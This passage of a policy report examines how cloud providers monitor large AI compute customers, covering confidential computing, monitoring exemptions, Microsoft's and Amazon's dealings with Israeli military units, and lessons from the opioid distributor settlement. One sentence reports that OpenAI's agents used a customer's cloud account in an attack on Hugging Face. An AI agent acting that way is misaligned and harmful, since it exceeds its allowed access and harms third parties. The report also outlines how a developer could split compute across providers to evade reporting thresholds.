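At the other end of the scale, the provider will always notice the customer, even if it doesn't know what the chips are for. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, 38,200 chips for 90 days cost about $165 million. A manager will have negotiated that contract, and the provider may have had to plan its data centres around it.

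The provider should record the speed of a customer's computation as well as the total, as Heim and colleagues recommend, because the customer may do only part of a training run on the provider's machines. A customer that uses 38,200 chips for 30 days performs only a third of the reportable total, but at the rate of a reportable run, so the provider has good reason to ask where the rest of the work is taking place.

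### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or moving through a network. A computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine could read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. Nothing outside that area, including the cloud provider's own software, can read the data.

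Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell this service, as Lu describes. Amazon designed its version so that its operators have no access to customer data. The operators do maintenance through a small set of commands that cannot reach the data.

Customers have good reasons to want this. It protects their trade secrets from thieves and from dishonest employees of the provider. It also protects AI developers from a provider that competes with them, reducing one of the dangers of the dual role. But it gives the provider a sound reason not to know what its customers are doing, and a provider with a conflict of interest may welcome that.

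To tell whether a provider could not monitor a customer or chose not to, an investigator can check whether it still reviewed the information that confidential computing leaves visible. The provider still knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can still measure power use and much of the network traffic. If it also stopped reviewing those records when the customer switched to confidential computing, it did so by choice.

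The same hardware could eventually let customers prove claims about their work. Its protected area can produce a signed statement about the software inside, which an outsider can check without seeing the software or data. A developer might use this to prove that it ran a required safety test or left certain data out of its training, and the hardware could send such proof directly to a regulator. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully tested such methods in commercial use. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

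Until such proofs are reliable, a regulator could let large customers hide their content as long as the provider keeps and reviews their metadata.

### Customers with reduced monitoring

Cloud providers also sell access to ready-made AI models. The provider's own software handles the prompts (the text and files that customers send to the model), so the provider can monitor them directly. Software typically scans prompts for signs of abuse, and the provider may store suspicious ones for its staff to read. Selling access to models is different from renting out raw compute, but it shows which customers providers exempt from monitoring when they can see everything.

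Large customers are often the ones who qualify for reduced abuse monitoring. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but customers who have a Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt by default. Microsoft accepts requests to modify abuse monitoring only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. OpenAI, which sells access to its own models, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and tells customers who want an exemption to contact its sales team.

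Microsoft and OpenAI impose further requirements, but their published criteria are mostly commercial. A customer qualifies by having a certain type of contract or a relationship with an account manager, and larger customers are more likely to have both.

There is a reasonable case for these exemptions. Hospitals and banks have legal duties to keep their clients' information confidential. The provider also knows more about a customer with an account manager than about somebody who signed up with a credit card, and automated scanning may continue even with an exemption. But exemptions weaken monitoring. When Microsoft approves one, it stores none of the customer's prompts, according to a post on its community site. In 2025 documentation, Microsoft acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

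Companies have recently tightened the rules for the most capable models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for many business customers who wanted its new model, Claude Fable 5. Under that arrangement, Anthropic had stored none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic says such rules apply wherever customers buy the model, including through other companies' clouds. A customer therefore can't avoid them by switching to a more lenient cloud provider.

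Amazon Web Services (AWS) changed its practice too. In older documentation for Bedrock, its service for using AI models, AWS said that abuse detection was fully automated and that no person reviewed prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now provides for all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review traffic that the software flags. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can still choose zero retention for its account, but Bedrock then blocks models that require retention.

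The companies soon made exceptions for some customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and the three big cloud providers. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5, and AWS gives 31 December 2026 as the end date. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

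Under the new system, software sends suspicious cases to the customer's own reviewers instead of Anthropic's staff, TechRadar reports. This works well for catching a bank employee who misuses the model, but poorly when the customer's managers ordered the misuse, since they would be reviewing themselves.

Who can read the prompts also depends on where the customer buys the model. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock customers had to share their prompts with Anthropic. AWS now says it doesn't pass retained data to model developers. Google Cloud still requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic. Sharing exposes more of the customer's secrets, but it means a second company could notice misuse.

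An exemption should be easy to withdraw when a customer comes under suspicion. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's exemption to investigate "severe risk activity", after which its staff may read flagged content. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to stop. Banks, by contrast, must keep their suspicious activity reports secret.

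An auditor should ask how many customers are exempt from monitoring and what share of usage they account for. If a provider has 10,000 customers and exempts 50 of them, it can truthfully say that it monitors 99.5 per cent of its customers. But if those 50 account for 60 per cent of usage, it monitors only 40 per cent of usage. The auditor should also ask who approved each exemption, for what reason, and how often the provider has refused or withdrawn one. If an exempt customer misuses the service, the provider may truthfully say it saw nothing, but the approval record will show who decided not to monitor that customer.

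### Privacy and free speech

Monitoring also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against know-your-customer duties in most of the AI industry. Its main example is a duty on AI developers to question customers about their cybersecurity work. It predicts that developers would flag every borderline case to avoid penalties, while criminals would lie. Anyone who stole the answers would learn which companies had which weaknesses. Researchers and journalists might also stop asking AI models legitimate questions if they thought officials could read the questions.

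The Cato Institute cites the Bank Secrecy Act as a warning, saying that in one year the law cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 IRS investigations. The last number understates the benefit, since other police and prosecutors also use the reports, but the cost is still a good argument against collecting information that nobody has time to read.

These objections are much weaker against checks on the few customers who rent enough chips to train an advanced model. The provider already has their billing records and wouldn't need to read their prompts. The Cato Institute itself accepts identity checks when a developer gives a small group early access to its most capable systems. But metadata can be sensitive too. A provider that competes with its customer could use it to learn when the customer is training a new model and how large the run is, so it should keep monitoring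 records away from its own AI teams.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment may also limit what the government can make providers do. It forbids unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies. Lu explains that a company can become the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Courts have let providers scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material because the law requires them to report what they find but not to search for it. A law that made cloud providers inspect training data, which they have no business reason to read, would be harder to defend.

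The constitutional protection probably doesn't extend to usage metadata. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that callers had no right to privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute the same way, while encrypted content would probably keep its protection. Courts haven't settled how far the protection extends to data in the cloud.

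Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a customer's files when software has flagged them but no employee has looked at them. A provider that wants its reports to be useful in court should therefore have a person examine the evidence, as long as the provider had a right to examine it.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also restricts the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts usually allow the government to make companies disclose plain commercial facts, such as the date and size of a training run. Lu thinks courts might object if providers had to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, which is a matter of opinion. She also argues that ordering a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would force it to contradict its promises to customers. The FBI and Apple fought over a similar question in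 2016, but the FBI got into the phone in dispute by other means before a court could settle it. Some legal scholars reply that purely functional software isn't speech.

Lu recommends limiting compulsory reports to objective metadata, and admits that this will make the scheme less useful to regulators. How much they lose depends on the duty they are enforcing. To apply the rule on remote access, a provider needs to know who owns the customer and which chips it rents. To report a large training run, it also needs the hours used and a rough classification of the job. It can do both without opening any of the customer's content, so it can rarely claim that it couldn't see a violation. But metadata can't show whether a developer ran its safety tests properly. If the law requires those tests, the proof will have to come from the developer or from an inspector with access to the developer's systems.

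## Examine how large cloud customers have been treated

Few public records show how a cloud provider dealt with a large customer under suspicion. The two best-documented cases involve the Israeli government. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. Google and Amazon had reportedly signed a contract that forbids them from doing anything similar.

In each case we can ask who discovered how the customer was using the service, what the provider could see, what it stood to lose, how it responded and how quickly. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and anonymous sources, and the companies have confirmed only some of it.

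### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, similar to the US National Security Agency. Journalists, not Microsoft, discovered how it was using Microsoft's Azure cloud. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to the unit. According to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, the AP also reported that the army used Azure to compile phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance.

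Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, and between them they had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

On 6 August the Guardian published a much more detailed account with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, engineers from both sides built a separate area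 within Azure, and the unit began storing the calls of millions of people.

Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. He said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

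| Reported claim | Evidence for it | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry stored data on Azure in the Netherlands | Microsoft's business records | Confirmed |
| The data included recordings of civilians' calls | Insiders and leaked documents | Says it never opened the data |
| Nadella supported the project | Insiders and leaked documents | Says he attended the meeting for 10 minutes, and denies that its leaders supported the project |
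| The recordings helped the army plan airstrikes | Three Israeli intelligence sources | Said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of harm |

After the August article, the Israeli army went further than Microsoft in its denial, saying that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings about the storage in the Netherlands.

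### What Microsoft could see

In its May statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own machines or the Israeli government's work on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why it missed the recordings, which were reportedly on its own cloud.

Smith gave a better explanation in September, when he wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that some of the Guardian's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. The reviewers had read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened the ministry's files. They had found records of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

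So Microsoft already held the evidence it acted on. It is harder to say whether it should have noticed that evidence earlier. A later Guardian report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost about $160,000 a month, or $1.9 million a year. A bill that size would not have stood out in an army's total spending, and an army can have lawful reasons to store large files.

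According to leaked documents described by +972 Magazine, the unit told Microsoft it wanted to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft engineers worked with the unit, and staff recorded daily contact with it. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio, and that "you don’t have to be a genius to figure it out".

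Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and had worked with the unit on cybersecurity. Both accounts could be partly true if people in Israel knew things that headquarters did not. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that the company's inquiry looked into this possibility. Some of the engineers had served in Unit 8200, and employees with an Israeli security clearance may not be free to tell American managers about a secret project.

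This may also be why the first review found nothing. If the reviewers depended on what local staff told them, they would have had the same gaps in knowledge as headquarters. Microsoft has not publicly explained the failure. A provider that says it found no evidence of misuse should therefore say where it looked and whom it asked.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to leaked documents. A total of $500 million would average $100 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the Intelligent Cloud division's revenue in the year to June 2026. OpenAI brought in about 240 times as much that year.

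The unit was powerful, but Microsoft did not depend on it. Still, the unit was worth more to Microsoft than the revenue it brought in. Staff described the partnership internally as "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure, and dozens of other Israeli army units bought cloud services from the company. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* later cited a report that Microsoft's defence contracts in Israel were due for renewal on a smaller scale and that some of the work had already gone to Amazon and Google.

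Pressure on Microsoft to act was also growing. In July 2025, 60 investors with $80 million of its shares asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI, and employees were protesting. In the incentive model, a provider weighs the risk of exposure, but the Guardian's article had already exposed Microsoft by the time it made its decision in September. That decision is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft would have done if it had discovered the recordings by itself.

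### A partial cut-off after 50 days

Microsoft announced the cut-off 50 days after the Guardian's article, which is quick for an inquiry into a foreign army that avoided opening any of the army's files. The announcement came seven months after the Associated Press report in February.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft disabled the storage. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the army did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so we don't know whether the data arrived there.

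Microsoft could have frozen the storage on 6 August, but that would have locked an army out of its own files because of a newspaper article that Microsoft had no quick way to check. I would not expect any provider to do that, and a rule requiring it would be easy to abuse. Microsoft could instead have acted on the February report, before the unit knew how much information the journalists had.

Microsoft restricted the account but did not close it, as the model predicts for large customers. It kept its wider relationship with the ministry, including its cybersecurity work, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with Microsoft's terms. Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials the unit had violated those terms. In public, Microsoft has been more careful, saying that it was taking steps to ensure compliance.

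Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called the cut-off "an important first step" and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, saw it as a sign that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit surveillance by states. Companies can do this, but here the cut-off ended only one supplier's services, and the surveillance probably continued.

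### Departures and new rules

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after Microsoft's global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that Microsoft France had taken over managing the subsidiary. Several other managers had also left. The Guardian also linked his departure to the inquiry, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026).

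Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that nobody had opened the ministry's content at any point. It promised five changes:

- a better human-rights review before it signs contracts related to national security;
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries;
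- periodic reviews of its policies when a project grows or a conflict changes the circumstances;
- clearer guidance to employees on what customers may do and when to raise a question;
- a channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The second change addresses the most specific weakness in the case, that employees may know things they can't tell headquarters. Davies and Abraham (2026) also single out this weakness in their Guardian report, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The first change might have led someone to ask in 2021 why an intelligence unit needed so much storage.

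Microsoft did not promise to check large customers' usage records against their declared purposes, though the periodic reviews could include this. Unless they do, the company will still depend on employees and journalists to notice when a customer's use has changed.

Microsoft also published only a summary. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that Microsoft left out the staff departures and that nobody had examined what the military data contained. A few weeks earlier, EFF, an American digital-rights group, had complained that Microsoft had not explained which services it had suspended, and that the public had to guess whether Haimovich's exit was connected with the investigation. The complaint was fair, because if Microsoft removed managers for hiding a customer's misuse, saying so would deter others much more than a quiet departure.

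### The terms of Project Nimbus

Microsoft could act because the ministry had accepted its ordinary terms of service. Google and Amazon may not be able to do the same under Project Nimbus, their $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. They have supplied cloud services to the government, including its military, under that contract since 2021.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reported in December 2024 that Israel had posted a 63-page overview of the contract on its procurement website. Under the contract, "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' usual terms, and the government "may make any use of any service" in their catalogues. Another document covers an online marketplace for other firms' software and rules out restrictions "of any kind" on how the government uses it.

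The stronger claims about Google and Amazon's contract with the Israeli government come from leaked finance ministry documents obtained by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The documents include what the outlets describe as a final version of the contract. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, which reproduces part of the Guardian's report, the companies may not suspend or withdraw the government's access even if the government has violated their terms of service. Israeli officials wanted this clause partly because they feared the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders.

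The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes a second demand, the "winking mechanism". If a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company would have to alert Israel with a secret signal.

Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. Their denial addresses the accusation about secret signals but not the one about suspension, because a company can generally give up its right to cut off a customer without breaking the law.

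Google has also said repeatedly that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy apply to Nimbus. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, a spokesperson repeated this and declined to discuss the contract's wording. The adjusted terms might still include many of Google's usual prohibitions, but outsiders can't check because the Israeli finance ministry calls the terms confidential. If the leaked clause is genuine, Google would lack its usual means of enforcing any prohibitions that remain.

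Before Google bid, a company lawyer warned executives in a December 2020 email, seen by The Intercept, that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract that the government could change unilaterally. He added that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if the government broke the rules on permitted use. He also noted that Google's business side thought the contract was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world.

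This is a conflict of interest at the point of sale. A provider that keeps its right to suspend service must weigh the customer's business against the harm when misuse comes to light. Under the reported clause, Google and Amazon made that choice in advance, when they most wanted the contract and had no specific misuse to consider. If either company suspended service now, it might lose the revenue and have to pay for breaking the contract.

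A government has a respectable reason to ask for such a clause. If its hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign company's machines, it can't let that company switch them off after a protest. That reason does much less to justify the same guarantee for an intelligence unit, and a contract can treat intelligence units differently from hospitals and tax offices.

### Amazon and 3.5 million photographs

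In November 2026 the Guardian published a new investigation of Amazon, which The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев* summarises in Russian. In early 2024 an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to AWS to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The department had already moved large databases into an isolated part of AWS in Tel Aviv that the army had received under Nimbus. Sources said that soldiers used the photographs to recognise people at temporary checkpoints in Gaza.

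AWS said that it can't see what customers store in its cloud and doesn't discuss customers without their consent. But *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), a strongly critical article, says the leaked documents indicate that the department told Amazon about the upload in advance. Both this article and Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) attribute the claim to the Guardian, so they don't independently confirm it.

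If the documents are accurate, Amazon knew about the photographs without opening any files, because its customer had described them. This greatly weakens the defence that a provider can't see its customers' content. Amazon also runs Rekognition itself, so its billing records should show who used the service and roughly how much.

We can't say that the department broke any rule, because the rules that apply to it are secret. The published accounts also don't report that Amazon restricted the department. If Amazon took as long to respond as Microsoft did after the Guardian's article, it would not announce anything until early January 2027. But Microsoft was able to disable the services once it decided to, while Amazon may have promised not to disable its own.

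If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to AWS, it left a provider that could suspend it for one that reportedly could not.

### Journalists and employees

Reporters did most of the detection in both cases, and they depended on insiders, including Microsoft and intelligence sources, and on leaked internal documents. The Nimbus overview is an exception because it was publicly available on the Israeli procurement website.

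Employees also pressured Microsoft in public. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025, and protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026). Shareholder pressure had less effect. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human-rights checks work.

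It would be unwise to design an arrangement that depends on such people, because they have to know about the misuse, care about it and be willing to risk their jobs. Staff who resigned from Google's AI division, DeepMind, over military sales said that oversight of how customers use the technology was inadequate and that colleagues feared criticising it would hurt their careers, according to ynet's *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (2026). Journalists also choose stories that readers will care about, so they may not cover an AI developer's failure to report a training run as they would a war with many civilian deaths.

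Microsoft's anonymous channel lowers the risk to employees, but the reports go to Microsoft, which has the conflict of interest. An employee who told a regulator or a journalist instead would not have to rely on Microsoft to act.

### What two public cases can't tell us

These cases show that a large provider can restrict a powerful government customer without opening its files, and that a provider's own review can miss what journalists later find. Like the cases of TD Bank and Cox, they don't show how often providers ignore problems, because a provider leaves no public record whether it ignores a problem or deals with it quietly.

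The public record is just as limited for last summer's best-known misuse of rented computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal in their attack on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions no step by Modal to detect or stop them, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

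The two Israeli cases also involve a single government and a war that divided the companies' staff. A large AI developer could be worth far more to its provider and attract fewer protests. The provider would then probably act more slowly than Microsoft did in 2025, though neither case can confirm this.

A regulator could learn more from the provider's internal records than from another scandal. It could ask for records of every investigation of the provider's 100 largest customers over the past three years, including the date of the first warning, who raised it and what the provider did. The Unit 8200 case would look like an isolated failure if the provider had investigated 30 of those customers on its own initiative and restricted five, but typical of how it learns about problems if every investigation had begun with a call from a journalist.

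## Keep monitoring decisions away from sales staff

The outcome of a case against a large customer often depends on who the investigator works for and who can overrule her. An account manager can stop an investigation without forbidding it. He can ask for another month, vouch for the customer or mention that the contract is up for renewal, and each of these will sound reasonable.

Six internal safeguards make this harder. An outsider can check each one by looking for the sign in the last column.

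| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| The head of monitoring reports to the chief lawyer or the board | A sales executive ends an investigation | Heads of monitoring leave soon after disputes with sales |
| Nobody's pay falls when the firm restricts an account | Staff protect a customer to protect their bonuses | Monitoring staff share a bonus pool based on cloud revenue |
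| Written triggers ignore a customer's revenue | Large customers get the benefit of the doubt | Large customers' cases stay open much longer |
| The firm records every overruled alert | A manager quietly closes a case | The record is empty, or every entry gives the same reason |
| Employees can report concerns safely | People who know about misuse keep quiet | Journalists receive tips and the hotline doesn't |
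| Contracts preserve the right to suspend | The firm finds misuse but can't act | Large customers have special terms that the monitoring staff never saw |

Three American drug distributors have had to adopt versions of the first five, after years of accusations that they shipped opioids to almost anyone who ordered them.

### Order limits and the people who set them

Drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. Federal law requires those that handle opioids to detect suspicious orders and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Orders count as suspicious if they are unusually large or frequent, or depart substantially from a normal pattern. Like a cloud provider, a distributor earns money from the customers it monitors.

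Drug distributors often set a threshold, or limit, on how much of a drug a pharmacy may buy in a given period. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much the firm will sell before anyone asks questions. Suppose a pharmacy may buy 10,000 oxycodone pills a month, and a salesperson gets the limit raised to 15,000. An order for 14,000 pills then triggers no alert, so the sale can go through without anyone ignoring one. In a 2019 lawsuit, New York's attorney general accused distributors of warning pharmacies that were close to their limits and helping them avoid being reported.

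McKesson, one of the three, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 over the same kind of failure. The Justice Department said that McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson acknowledged missing some orders it should have detected. It also agreed to stop selling controlled drugs from distribution centres in four states for several years.

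McKesson and TD Bank both had monitoring programmes on paper. McKesson's existed throughout the period covered by the larger penalty, because the company had promised better monitoring in 2008.

### The terms of the 2022 settlement

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now called Cencora) agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims by states and local governments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Michigan's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022) records that they did so without admitting liability. They also agreed to follow rules on how they monitor pharmacies until about April 2032. The rules fill dozens of pages in an exhibit to the agreement, *Injunctive Relief* (2022).

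Each distributor must have a chief diversion control officer. "Diversion" is the trade's word for the leaking of medicines into illegal use. Monitoring staff may not report to the sales department, and salespeople have no say in their hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal. Only monitoring staff or qualified consultants may approve new customers, set thresholds or suspend an account. Salespeople must pass on what they know about compliance problems but may not interfere in the decision.

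Under the rules on thresholds, the firm may not tell a pharmacy what its threshold is, warn it that it is getting close or suggest that it ask for a higher one. If a pharmacy asks for an increase anyway, monitoring staff must find out why, review three months of its data and write down their reasons for any increase. The firm must block and report any order above the threshold. Every year it must also get new questionnaires from 500 customers, including the 250 that buy the most of the riskiest drugs, so that large customers are reviewed even if they never trigger an alert.

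In AmerisourceBergen's *Injunctive relief terms joint customer letter*, the distributors told pharmacies that monitoring staff make threshold decisions without input from sales. This is useful to pharmacists who would otherwise call their sales representative, but it is only the firms' own description of how they work.

The settlement bars firms from basing commissions on opioid sales targets, though they may pay salespeople on total sales, opioids included. It also bars them from cutting a salesperson's pay because monitoring staff suspended a customer. A neocloud would struggle to copy the ban on targets because it sells little except AI computing power and would have little else to base commissions on. It could easily copy the protection against lost pay, but a salesperson who signed up a bad customer would then keep the commission. The firm should therefore take the commission back if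 the salesperson concealed a warning.

The distributor must also record why it kept a customer after an investigation. A documented decision made in good faith can't by itself count as a breach of the terms. This partly protects careful firms, whose own records could otherwise be used against them. It may also encourage staff to write a plausible justification for keeping a customer, so someone outside the firm should review a sample of these decisions.

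The settlement does not fully separate monitoring from sales among senior executives. The chief diversion control officer may report to the chief lawyer or to the executive in charge of US pharmaceutical distribution, who runs the business that makes the sales. Each firm's oversight committee excludes salespeople but may include senior executives who manage them. A cloud provider should close both gaps. It should keep the settlement's rule that a board committee can review the officer's appointment, pay and replacement, and it could also require the committee's consent before anyone dismisses her.

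The Congressional Research Service notes reports that the strict thresholds made some pharmacies hesitant to order and dispense certain drugs, including buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction. Secret limits with automatic blocking make honest customers cautious too. A cloud provider can avoid some of this caution by publishing its triggers, provided they are based on things that are hard to hide, such as the number of chips.

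### A clearinghouse that sees orders across firms

A pharmacy can stay under every distributor's threshold by splitting its orders. If three distributors each allow it 10,000 pills and it buys 9,000 from each, it gets 27,000 pills without any of them seeing anything odd.

The settlement therefore requires the three distributors to fund a clearinghouse, an outside contractor that collects data on all their medicine sales, by drug, date, quantity and customer. It also collects the names of pharmacies that a distributor has dropped or turned away because of concerns about controlled drugs. State officials may search the database without limit. Distributors can see a pharmacy's total orders, but not which competitor filled them.

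Together, the distributors pay $7.5 million a year for the first two years and $3 million a year for the next eight. That adds up to $39 million, about 0.2 per cent of the settlement.

National Opioid Settlement's *Clearinghouse RFP* (2022), which invited contractors to bid, divides the work into two phases, starting with data collection and reporting. Later, the clearinghouse might set thresholds itself and tell distributors which orders to hold. But any distributor can opt out of that part at any time, and the distributors choose half of the panel that oversees the clearinghouse. The firms expected the clearinghouse to be running about a year after the settlement took effect. McKesson's website still describes the clearinghouse's benefits in the future tense, so the design is better evidence than the results.

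Cloud providers likewise see only what a customer rents from them. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 38,200 H100s on the assumptions used earlier. A developer could get 39,000 by renting 13,000 from each of three providers, and each provider would see only a third of the total. Training one model across three companies' data centres is harder than splitting an order for pills, because the machines have to exchange data constantly, but a developer could run different stages of the work in different data centres.

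Hiding competitors' names would protect AI developers less than it protects pharmacies. If a provider rents 10,000 chips to a developer and learns that the developer has 60,000 in total, it knows that its competitors supply the other 50,000. That information is useful to a provider that also competes with the developer. A cloud clearinghouse should send the totals only to the regulator and tell providers only that a customer has passed the threshold.

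### The distributors' defence

Cabell County in West Virginia and its largest city, Huntington, took the three distributors to trial instead of settling. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024), the county and city sued in 2017, claiming that the distributors shipped more opioids than they "knew or should have known" any legitimate market could absorb. CBS News reports that the distributors shipped 81 million pills over eight years. That is more than 100 pills a year for each of the county's roughly 95,000 residents.

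The distributors answer that doctors, most of them acting in good faith, prescribed the pills at a time when medical opinion favoured treating pain more aggressively. They say pharmacies ordered enough to fill those prescriptions, and that distributors saw only the bulk orders, not the patients. One of their lawyers told the court that "high prescribing is not evidence of wrongdoing" (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*).

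District Judge David Faber accepted this defence in 2022. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit reversed him and held that over-distribution of opioids can be a public nuisance under West Virginia law, reviving a claim that Claims Journal (2025) puts at $2.5 billion. On 18 November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again. He found that the plaintiffs had essentially argued that the volume was unreasonable in itself, and he asked how it could be unreasonable to fill orders for prescriptions written in good faith. Varona (2026), in *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*, adds that the county had not proved that any drugs were diverted while the distributors controlled them. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Jenkins that they will appeal.

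Distributors also won in Maryland, where the highest court threw out a $153 million judgment for Baltimore against McKesson and Cencora in April 2026 (The Spokesman-Review, *Maryland Supreme Court vacates Baltimore’s $153 million opioid verdict, sends case back*). The court sent the case back to the trial court, but a retired federal judge told the newspaper that the city had in effect lost.

The opioid settlement doesn't prove that sales interests caused the epidemic, because the three firms admitted nothing in it and the latest rulings favour them. But those rulings concern who should pay for the epidemic, not whether salespeople should take part in decisions about thresholds. The firms must still follow the monitoring terms because they agreed to them.

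A cloud provider could similarly defend itself by saying that demand for AI was booming and a large order proves nothing, and it would often be right. A good trigger therefore combines order size with a specific discrepancy, such as an undeclared training run or a payment from a company missing from the ownership records.

### One alert from detection to decision

Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $400 million a year for 39,000 H100s and says it uses them to serve an existing model to the public. The law requires it to declare large training runs, and it has declared none. For two weeks its chips have been steadily busy, with almost no outside traffic. A provider that adapted the settlement's terms might handle the case like this:

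1. **Day 0.** Software opens a case because the account meets a written trigger: more than 10,000 chips, two weeks of activity that looks like training, and no declared run. The trigger doesn't mention revenue. Nobody at the provider can delete the entry.
2. **Days 1 to 3.** An analyst compares the billing and network records with the customer's stated purpose. The account manager must hand over anything relevant, including notes of sales meetings, but may not discuss the case with the customer.
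3. **Day 4.** The analyst asks the customer for an explanation within ten days. Every customer gets the same deadline.
4. **Day 14.** If the answer doesn't explain the records, the head of monitoring stops the customer from renting more chips, which she can do without anyone's permission. If the law requires a report to the authorities, she sends it now.
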